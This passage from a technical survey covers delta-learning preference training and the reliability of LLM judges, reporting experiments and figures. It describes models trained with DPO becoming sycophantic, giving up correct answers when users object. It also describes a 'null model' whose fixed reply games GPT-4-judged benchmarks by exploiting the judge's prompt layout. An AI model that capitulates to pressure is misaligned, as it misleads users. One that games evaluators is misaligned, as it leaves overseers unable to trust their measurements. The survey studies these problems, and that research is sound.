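Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started with UltraFeedback and its GPT-4 grades. They removed every answer from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. That excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and left Vicuna-33B as the best remaining model. They then trained two Llama models that were already rated higher than any of the remaining models. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

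| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training the two students to imitate the preferred answers made both clearly worse, while training them to prefer those answers over even weaker ones made both slightly better. GPT-4 still picked the preferred answers, so this pilot shows only that the answers can be weak.

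The next experiment needed no judge because a program could count the bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for some. The team trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
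| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Both answers in the three-over-two pairs had fewer headings than the student already wrote, yet the student learned to write far more. In one sample, nearly every word became a heading. The DPO loss doesn't limit the gap between the two answers, so the student learned to add headings without learning how many to use. SFT on nine headings also overshot, but by much less.

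In a third experiment, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. (SFT used the model's most likely answers, so the earlier result that training on its own random samples changes nothing does not apply.) The differences are small, but together with the headings result they show that training on a contrast between answers helps only if the better answer is labelled as preferred, and a judge is just one possible source of that label.

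Geng's team call the difference in quality between the two answers the "delta". They hypothesize that a student can learn from the delta to produce answers better than the preferred one, even when imitating the preferred answer would not help the student or would make it worse.

### Tülu 3 without GPT-4o

*Tulu 3* (2024) provides a realistic test because it describes a leading open post-training recipe. The student was Llama 3.1 8B after SFT. The developers followed UltraFeedback's grading method and Zephyr's way of choosing winners and losers, but they used newer models. Some of the models that wrote the answers had around 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o graded them. In some pairs, the student wrote one of the answers. The developers then trained the student on 271,409 pairs with a version of DPO that divides each log-probability ratio by the answer's length.

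Geng and colleagues estimate that grading with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. They kept the same prompts and starting student model, but had Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct write every winning answer and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct write every losing one. No judge graded the answers, and generating them took about 6% of the original computation. The table shows the results on 11 benchmarks, along with the 3B model's own scores.

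| Benchmark | Qwen 3B itself | Student before | After Qwen 3B over 1.5B | After Tülu 3's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| MATH | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
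| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| DROP (reasoning) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 87.4 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Average | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The two sets of pairs did about equally well. The 0.4-point difference means little because Geng's team tried several settings and kept the best of five random seeds, much as the Tülu developers had done.

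Calling the 3B model weak slightly overstates the evidence for the hypothesis. It matched the student on average, but it was ahead on seven of the 11 benchmarks and had twice the student's score on MATH. The student's large gain on MATH may therefore come partly from learning from a model that was better at math. IFEval is clearer evidence, because the student started seven points ahead of the 3B model and gained another seven. When the student was trained to prefer Llama 3B's answers to Llama 1B's, its GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3B itself scored only 75.7. The student's overall average after this training was 61.1.

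The recipe also worked on another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Its average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, against 54.8 with its developers' own judged pairs.

To test the verdict separately, the team had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs. Its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and the student trained on them averaged 62.9, half a point less than with the size rule. GPT-4o's labels raised TruthfulQA by nearly five points but lowered AlpacaEval 2. The team suspect that the labels favoured longer answers, a bias AlpacaEval 2 corrects for. For this set of answers, a strong judge gave no overall improvement over simply preferring the bigger model's answer.

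### How good the answers must be, and how far apart

Geng's team then paired the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with one another and trained the student on answers from each of the 21 pairs. GPT-4o graded samples of the answers from 1 to 5, and the team used these grades only to measure the gap in quality within each pair. The student's final score rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's own data fell on the flat part of the same curve.

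Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. In both cases, the student became less likely to write either answer. This can happen with DPO, as the first section showed, and it may do more harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good answers less likely.

With DPO, better winners helped up to the student's own level, but little beyond it. Winners from the 1.5B model, which was 11 points weaker than the student on average, produced smaller gains than winners from the 3B model. SFT improved the student only when the writer was stronger than the student, and the gain grew with the writer's strength. Still, the best DPO run with 3B winners beat SFT on the 72B model's answers.

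### Why two poor teachers can help

The team prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. Such a model can be pictured as an arrow, and if the data are evenly spread in all directions, its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the true one. Training the student to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's adds the better teacher's arrow to the student's and subtracts the worse teacher's.

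The better teacher's arrow lies closer to the truth, so the difference between the two teachers' arrows points partly towards the truth, however poor both teachers are. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. With thousands of dimensions, those errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's, so they rarely reinforce its mistakes. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the theorem implies that at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

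The guaranteed improvement may be tiny. If all the errors in this example are exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. With further training, the teachers' errors dominate and accuracy falls towards 57%, lower than either teacher's. The theorem explains how such learning is possible, but not the size of the benchmark gains, which were much larger and came from language models rather than logistic regression.

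### The strong teacher in the background

Geng's student had already gone through SFT on a large set of demonstrations, some written by people and some by GPT-4o. The weak pairs therefore replaced the strong judge in the second stage of training, but the first stage still relied on strong teachers. Geng did not test weak pairs on a student that had only been pre-trained. Zephyr's results suggest that they would work poorly, since DPO without SFT left Zephyr's student unable to hold a conversation.

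The earlier SFT also makes the comparison with imitation less general. Geng and colleagues note that a student already trained on stronger demonstrations may have less to gain from imitating Qwen 72B than a base model would.

The two small Qwen models also received strong supervision. Alibaba post-trained both, and the difference between them reflects whatever the larger one learned better from that training. The size rule is cheap for the developer because someone else has already paid to improve the larger model.

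### What else the contrast teaches

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later open model family, adopts delta learning. For the reasoning model, it pairs good answers that no longer helped when used for SFT with much worse ones. For the 7B instruction-following model, it uses 125,000 pairs with a Qwen3-32B answer as the winner and a Qwen3-0.6B answer as the loser, and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models.

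Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a side effect of DPO. They asked models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then objected with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The Olmo model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Retraining on only one kind of pair showed that the delta pairs caused most of the increase.

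The pairs contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% were conversations of more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. But Qwen3-32B gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO passed that difference on to the student. The student gave in 35% of the time after training on the original labels and 0.6% of the time after training on reversed labels. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of writers, the ratio between the writers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the winning answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

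Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain the general problem with a short formula. Suppose the winner's writer shows some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, in a share p of its answers, and the loser's writer in a share q. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick the winner with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p − q|.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the winner 75% of the time. More prompts do not help, because the same two models write every pair. When many models write the answers, bullet points appear sometimes in the winning answer and sometimes in the losing one, so they predict the winner less reliably.

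Curci's team compared judged pairs of answers from many models with pairs made by having just two models answer the same prompts. The judged pairs improved all six of the team's main students on average. Pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B made three of the six worse and helped the others little or not at all. For another student, OLMo2-1B-SFT, the judged pairs raised the score by 4.8 points, while two-model pairings lowered it by 0.1 on average.

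This result conflicts with Geng's, and length may be part of the reason. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than its rival's in 82% of cases, while winners in the judged set were longer in 55%. Geng's winners were slightly shorter than the losers on average. Length can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of OLMo models whose answers were almost the same length also did badly. For one such pair, formatting alone separated winners from losers well on school mathematics problems.

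The judged set differed from the single pairs both in which models wrote the answers and in how the winners were chosen. To separate the two effects, Curci and colleagues built another set from nine models without a judge, choosing winners by the models' benchmark scores. Three of four students gained more from this set than from single pairs. Gemma2-2B's average gain, for example, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. But all four gained much less than they did from the judged set. Variety among the writers seems to explain part of the difference. The judge's verdicts are the most likely source of the rest, because a judge can choose a weaker model's answer when it is better.

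A judge does not remove unwanted differences that correlate with quality. Blank's team found that the GPT-4.1 pairs also made the student more likely to give in, though by less than half as much as the full data did. Stronger models tend to give in more often and win more comparisons.

### A more accurate judge can teach more slowly

Which capable model serves as judge seems to matter little. The *Tulu 3* team had five models judge the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then trained a student on each set of verdicts. The students' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. None of the five was a reasoning model, and all were probably competent judges, so the test provides little evidence about poor ones. PaLM 2 XS is better evidence about poor judges, because it agreed with people only 63% of the time but was still useful.

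Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only one of the things a student needs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which is

E[ (r(y) − r̄)² ],

where r̄ is the average reward and the average runs over answers the student itself writes. PPO and GRPO learn from differences in reward, so if the student's usual answers all get nearly the same reward, there is little to learn from, even if the tiny differences rank them perfectly.

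The student in the earlier example gives vague, sound and excellent answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Judge P scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, which is the right order. Judge Q scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, wrongly putting sound answers first. The reward variance is about 0.01 with P and 0.21 with Q. In the simplest kind of model, where each answer has its own parameter, the student's true expected reward initially rises 44 times as fast with Q, because vague and sound answers make up 99% of what the student writes and only Q separates them clearly. Later, Q's mistake would teach the student to avoid excellent answers in favour of sound ones.

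Razin's team proved that low reward variance slows training for any reward model, and tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a strong public reward model to supply the true rewards. A reward model that ranked every pair of the student's answers correctly but had a variance of 0.11 improved the student much more slowly than a trained one that ranked only 66% of pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. The team had made the perfectly accurate model by compressing the true rewards into a narrower range. For the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward.

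Across the few reward models tested, variance correlated at 0.83 with the student's true improvement after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. With longer training, the students of imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and could get worse. The best reward model also depended on the student, since a judge may clearly distinguish one student's typical answers but barely distinguish another's. The theory covers training on numerical rewards. DPO on a fixed set of choices doesn't use the scores, so a judge's narrow range of scores does no harm there unless it produces ties.

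### When the verdict is wrong

Studies of noisy labels usually assume that each verdict is wrong with some fixed probability η. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) requires η to be below one half, since above that the verdicts would be wrong more often than right. At the first step of DPO, every pair has the same weight in the student's update, so each wrong verdict roughly cancels a right one, leaving a share 1 − 2η of the signal from a perfect judge. With 20% of verdicts wrong, 60% remains. Because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, the developers would need nearly three times as many pairs to match the clarity of a perfect judge's signal. With a judge that is right 63% of the time, they would need about 15 times as many, which they could afford if each verdict costs little.

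With a fixed number of pairs, wrong labels do make the student worse. In an experiment from *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced DPO's result on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 8.7%. A variant that penalises only the riskiest tokens in the losing answer lost 2.9%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes another remedy, cDPO, which uses the noise rate to turn each hard verdict into a probability. With a noise rate of 20%, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' rewards is log 4, or about 1.4, so the student gains nothing by widening it further.

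Such corrections make results slightly worse when the judge is good. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) flipped labels in UltraFeedback at increasing rates, and every method performed worse as the rate rose. Its robust versions of DPO did slightly worse than standard DPO when few labels were wrong and better only when many were.

Geng's size rule disagreed with GPT-4o on about 20% of pairs too, yet the student trained on it lost nothing on average. This is probably because the two disagreed mostly on pairs whose answers were about equally good, where either choice was fine. Random flips also affect pairs in which one answer is clearly better. They are still a mild test in one respect, because they favour no particular kind of answer and their effects partly cancel. A judge that always prefers the longer answer makes errors that all favour length, and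 training on more pairs only strengthens that preference in the student.

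## How far can a judge's verdicts be trusted?

The pattern in a judge's errors matters as much as their number. A 2023 study found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which made it look like a cheap substitute for human graders. The same study found that swapping the order of two answers could reverse GPT-4's verdict. Newer judges do better on only some of these tests. A separate problem arises when the same family of models writes the training data, labels the pairs and grades the trained student model.

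### Agreement with people

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had six models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had only been pre-trained, to GPT-4. The team collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of these answers. They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and a person, give the same verdict on a random question. The table shows the results for the first question in each conversation.

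| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The agreement figures that exclude ties are better known, but they leave out 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. In those comparisons, either GPT-4 or the person called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the public 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them.

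The method of counting also slightly overstates GPT-4's reliability relative to people's. If three people vote A, A and B, two of them picked at random agree only a third of the time, but a GPT-4 vote for A agrees with two-thirds of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared individual votes with the majority, which people matched 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%.

Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. The lower figure is the better guide to verdicts used in training, because two answers from the same student model are usually close in quality.

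When a person disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, the team showed them its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Perhaps the explanations contained points they had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong verdict.

### The order of the answers

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues sampled two answers from GPT-3.5 to each question and showed them to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and the first version of Claude on 24%. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first on 30% of the pairs and whichever came second on 5%. This was a hard test, since the answers were sometimes indistinguishable even to people. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent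 98.8% of the time.

Judges from 2025 still give contradictory verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) used two collections of long texts, WP-Bench and MA. The two studies count contradictions slightly differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

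| Judge | Material | Contradictory verdicts after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Pairs of answers | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Pairs of answers | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Pairs of answers | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Long texts (WP-Bench) | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Long texts (WP-Bench) | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Long texts (MA) | 55.6% |

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs, so GPT-5.2 was about as inconsistent on these long texts as random guessing. A contradiction rate well above 50% suggests a strong preference for one position.

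*Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of strong judges, but it measures something different. It reports how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.2 for the small Qwen3 8B. A judge could reverse 40% of its verdicts when the answers are swapped and still score zero, as long as half of the reversals favoured each position. In training, such reversals would add noise, and a consistent preference for one position would do more harm unless the developers varied the order of the answers.

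Position bias can favour either the first or the second answer. When *BayesJudge* (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second, by 273 to 27. Yet in a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The tasks and prompts differed, so a correction estimated on one task could worsen the bias on another.

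The usual remedy for position bias is to ask for a verdict in both orders and count a win only if the two agree. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023, treating contradictory verdicts as ties. This doubles the number of calls and can leave many pairs undecided. In *WARP* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 46% of comparisons. When the five judges in that study expressed a preference, they agreed on its direction 85–100% of the time. The remaining verdicts were much more dependable, but a developer making preference pairs this way might have to discard nearly half of them. Randomising the order instead takes half as many calls and removes the bias on average, but leaves the noise.

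If the judge gives a score for the difference between two answers, the two orders can also show how much of the score comes from position. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents, uses

effect = ( s(A, B) − s(B, A) ) / 2 and residual = ( s(A, B) + s(B, A) ) / 2,

where s is positive when the judge favours the agent shown first. Suppose (with invented scores) that A leads by 0.6 when it comes first and by only 0.2 when it comes second, so s(B, A) is −0.2. The effect is 0.4 in A's favour and the residual is 0.2, the bonus for coming first. In a comparison between agents of clearly different quality, all five of the study's measures kept their direction after the swap.

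A judge can pass every swap test and still be inaccurate, as it would if it always preferred the text with more commas. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to its prompt, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had six small judges decide which of two texts was easier for students to read. They contradicted themselves mostly on pairs of similar difficulty, and a judge's consistency poorly predicted how well its ranking matched the human one.

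### The length of the answers

Length bias is harder to isolate, because a longer answer may really be better. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and put a rephrased copy of each list in front of the original, which added words but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. So GPT-4 could usually spot blatant repetition, but the test doesn't show how it judges answers that are longer because they include unnecessary detail.

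AlpacaEval deals with length after the verdicts are in. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the evaluator's preferences. For each prompt, it models the log-odds that the evaluator prefers the student's answer to the rival's as

θ + φ · tanh( Δ / s ) + ψ · γ.

Here θ is the general difference in quality between the two models, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of Δ. The last term allows for prompts that suit one model more than the other, and γ is the prompt's difficulty. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding.

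Once the regression has estimated φ, the benchmark sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. The result estimates what the evaluator would have preferred if the answers had been equally long. Suppose θ is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the prompt term is zero. The predicted win rate is σ(0.8), or 69%, with the length term and σ(0.2), or 55%, without it.

Correcting for answer length makes the benchmark much harder to influence by writing longer or shorter answers. Dubois and colleagues told one version of GPT-4 to be either concise or verbose. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction, and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98.

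The regression removes the part of the verdicts that correlates with length, including any credit for useful extra detail. It leaves other preferences in place, such as those for headings or a confident tone. It also doesn't change the verdicts used in training, so a student model can still learn to write long answers and lose only part of the benefit at evaluation.

Recent judges may be less biased toward long answers. *Reliability without Validity* reports correlations between length and verdict below 0.01 for the strongest Gemini and Claude models. But a simple correlation can also be near zero when a judge's length bias happens to offset a difference in quality. The regression has a similar weakness, though the prompt term and the comparison of many answers from the same two models reduce it.

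### Questions the judge cannot answer

One of Zheng and colleagues' test problems was to find the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 correctly answered $280 when it solved the problem by itself. When it judged answers of $115 and $295, it worked through the sum, got $295, and marked the second answer correct.

GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced the errors to 6, though it often copied a mistake from the answers in front of it. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then giving it that solution as a reference, reduced them to 3. Since GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, the improvement came from solving the problem without seeing the candidates' mistakes, rather than from any new knowledge.

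That remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. Judges that agreed well with people overall did badly on questions they couldn't answer. Giving the judges correct references written by people helped a lot. With these references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human graders better than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

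*JudgeBench* (2024) shows that a judge's own reference answer may help little on hard questions. Each pair in the benchmark contains one correct and one incorrect answer. After writing its own reference answer, GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 75% in mathematics but only 51% on knowledge questions. Newer models can answer many more of these questions, but they presumably have the same weakness on harder ones.

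On questions like these, a judge's feedback can teach a model little more than the judge's own demonstrations would. A human-written reference answer might help the judge, but the model could be trained on that answer as a demonstration instead.

### A preference for its own writing

A judge might also favour text that resembles its own. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and Claude gave itself one about 25 points higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The team thought their data too limited to say whether this was a real bias, since GPT-4 and Claude also favoured some other models.

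In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to become better or worse at recognising their own summaries. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This suggests that recognition is a cause of the preference, although fine-tuning can change other abilities too.

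Tests of recent frontier models have found little self-preference. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) had GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet rate GPT-5's answers to questions designed to expose social bias, and the two judges gave very similar scores. *AgentLens* compared two frontier coding agents of similar quality. Switching judges moved the scores by about 4% of their full range and changed some borderline decisions, but both judges preferred the agent based on GPT-5.5. These studies compare one model's ratings with another's, so they would miss a preference that both judges share. They also use fairly specific criteria, which may leave a judge's stylistic preferences less influence on the scores.

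### When one family writes the data and grades the result

A model trained on GPT-4's answers writes like GPT-4. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this resemblance leads GPT-4 to score the model higher than another judge would.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then used SFT to train a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. Both models had only been pre-trained beforehand, so earlier post-training by another model couldn't complicate the result. All three teachers then judged the students against each other. These are the AlpacaEval 2.0 results for two of the Mistral students:

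| Evaluator | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each evaluator ranked its own student higher. The team's leakage score is the average percentage by which a student's result under its own teacher exceeds its mean result under the two evaluators. GPT-4o's student scored 55.1% under GPT-4o, which is 19.9% above its mean of 45.95%. Gemini's student gained 16.9%, so the leakage score is 18.4%.

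Averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, the score for this pair of teachers was 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. The Llama and Gemini pair also scored high, but the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored close to zero. GPT-4o and Llama may write in similar styles or prefer similar answers, so that each evaluator treats both students alike. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that either evaluator is neutral. High scores also don't show which of the two evaluators is further from human opinion. To find out, the team had people compare the students' answers to 100 questions, and Gemini appeared to favour its student most and Llama least.

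Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and evaluator, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| How the evaluator is related to the student's training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It wrote the demonstrations | 23.6% |
| It taught the model that wrote the demonstrations | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative wrote them (GPT-4o taught, GPT-4 Turbo graded) | 8.9% |
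| A more distant relative wrote them (GPT-4o taught, GPT-3.5 Turbo graded) | 2.8% |
| It only judged pairs of answers, for DPO | 5.2% |

The second row means that a preference can survive two generations of training, so a developer who uses someone else's open model to write demonstrations may not know whose preferences the demonstrations reflect. Mixing in human or other data reduced the score roughly in proportion to the amount added, with no safe threshold below which the score vanished.

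In the last row, the DPO students learned first from human-written answers and then from verdicts by GPT-4o or Gemini, and they picked up much less that appealed specifically to their judge. Sharma and colleagues used one model as both judge and evaluator, which seemed to favor training on feedback. But when GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, training on them may have had the larger advantage. Replacing the evaluator with Claude did not remove this problem, because Claude then wrote the demonstrations too. Li's scores don't show how much this changed Sharma's results, because the two studies used different models and versions of AlpacaEval.

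The judges didn't need to recognise their students. When Li's team showed GPT-4o two answers and asked which came from its student, it was right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three, so the students' answers did carry traces of their teachers.

Style and format seem to account for a large part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers without changing their meaning, the GPT and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% with the style removed, and to 9.8% with the formatting removed. Rewriting made little difference to the GPT and Llama score, which was already small.

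Instructing the judge to be impartial did not help. On human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4's students, GPT-4's error rates for and against its students differed by 17.8 points without a remedy and by 18.3 when the prompt warned it to be impartial. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict reduced the gap to 15.6. Only estimating the bias from similar human-labelled comparisons and correcting for it reduced the gap substantially, to 7.3.

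Developers without human labels can use judges from other model families. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families matched human verdicts better than one large judge, was less biased towards any one family and cost less than a seventh as much. A second judge can also check the first. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write answers and grade them, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade a subsample. The two judges' average scores for faithfulness to the sources were 0.879 and 0.860. GPT-5.1 wrote both answers in every pair, so any preference for its own style would have helped both.

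A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. If GPT-4o and Llama favor the same kinds of answers, as their near-zero leakage score may indicate, using both as judges will hide that bias.

### A reply that answers nothing

Agreement tests use ordinary answers, and a judge may be far less reliable on other kinds. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind MT-Bench, made this point in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question. The text was useless as an answer, but they designed it to exploit the layout of the judge's prompt.

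With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the null model had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 83.0% on Arena-Hard. It scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers could design its text without seeing the benchmarks' questions. The correction for length didn't prevent these results, because the text didn't win by being long.

No honest developer would submit such a model, and anyone who read two of its replies would notice the trick. The result shows that the judge's 85% agreement with people applies to the kind of answers used to measure it, not to every text a model could produce. It doesn't show that the same benchmarks misjudge ordinary students nearly as badly. Reading a sample of the winning answers takes little effort, and no statistical correction can replace it.

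### How much human labelling can a judge save?

Human labels can reveal a judge's bias, so people could check a few answers and let the judge grade the rest. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much labelling this can save.

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time. If people check 900 randomly chosen answers, their estimate of that rate has a standard error of one percentage point. A judge that rejects every bad answer and one in nine good ones agrees with people 90% of the time, but it passes only 80% of the answers. Used alone, it would underestimate the rate by ten points, however many answers it graded.

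To correct this, the developers can combine the two sources:

estimate = h + λ · ( J − j ).

Here h is the share of the checked answers that people accept, j is the share of them that the judge accepts, and J is the share it accepts in a much larger set. The estimate starts from h, and the judge's verdicts only adjust it for whether the checked answers were easier than usual. In this example, the best weight λ is 0.5. If people accept 91% of the checked answers, and the judge accepts 81% of them but 80% of the larger set, the estimate is 91 − 0.5 × (81 − 80), or 90.5%.

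With an unlimited supply of the judge's verdicts, the number of human labels needed for a given precision is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. For this judge ρ² is 0.44, so 500 human labels combined with its verdicts give about the same precision as 900 human labels alone.

Another judge might also agree with people 90% of the time, but accept half of the bad answers and wrongly reject an equal number of good ones. Its errors would balance, and it would pass exactly 90% of the answers. Even so, ρ² would be only about 0.20, and the developers would still need about 720 labels. They couldn't trust the judge's 90% pass rate, because they wouldn't know that its errors balanced until people had checked enough answers.

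Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate at its task than the model it grades. In that case, no unbiased method can more than double the value of each human label, however many verdicts the judge supplies. Anyone testing a new model that may be better than every available judge is usually in this situation. In the team's experiments, larger gains were rare and occurred only when a leading model graded much weaker ones. GPT-4 grading a 7-billion-parameter student in 2023 was closer to that favourable case.

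A judge's rate of agreement with people only loosely limits how biased its scores can be. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of answers, its estimate of a model's score can be too high or too low by up to 1 − r. The judge's errors on two models could go in opposite directions, so without further assumptions it can rank them reliably only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. Real judges usually do much better than this worst case, but the differences between training recipes are often less than five points.

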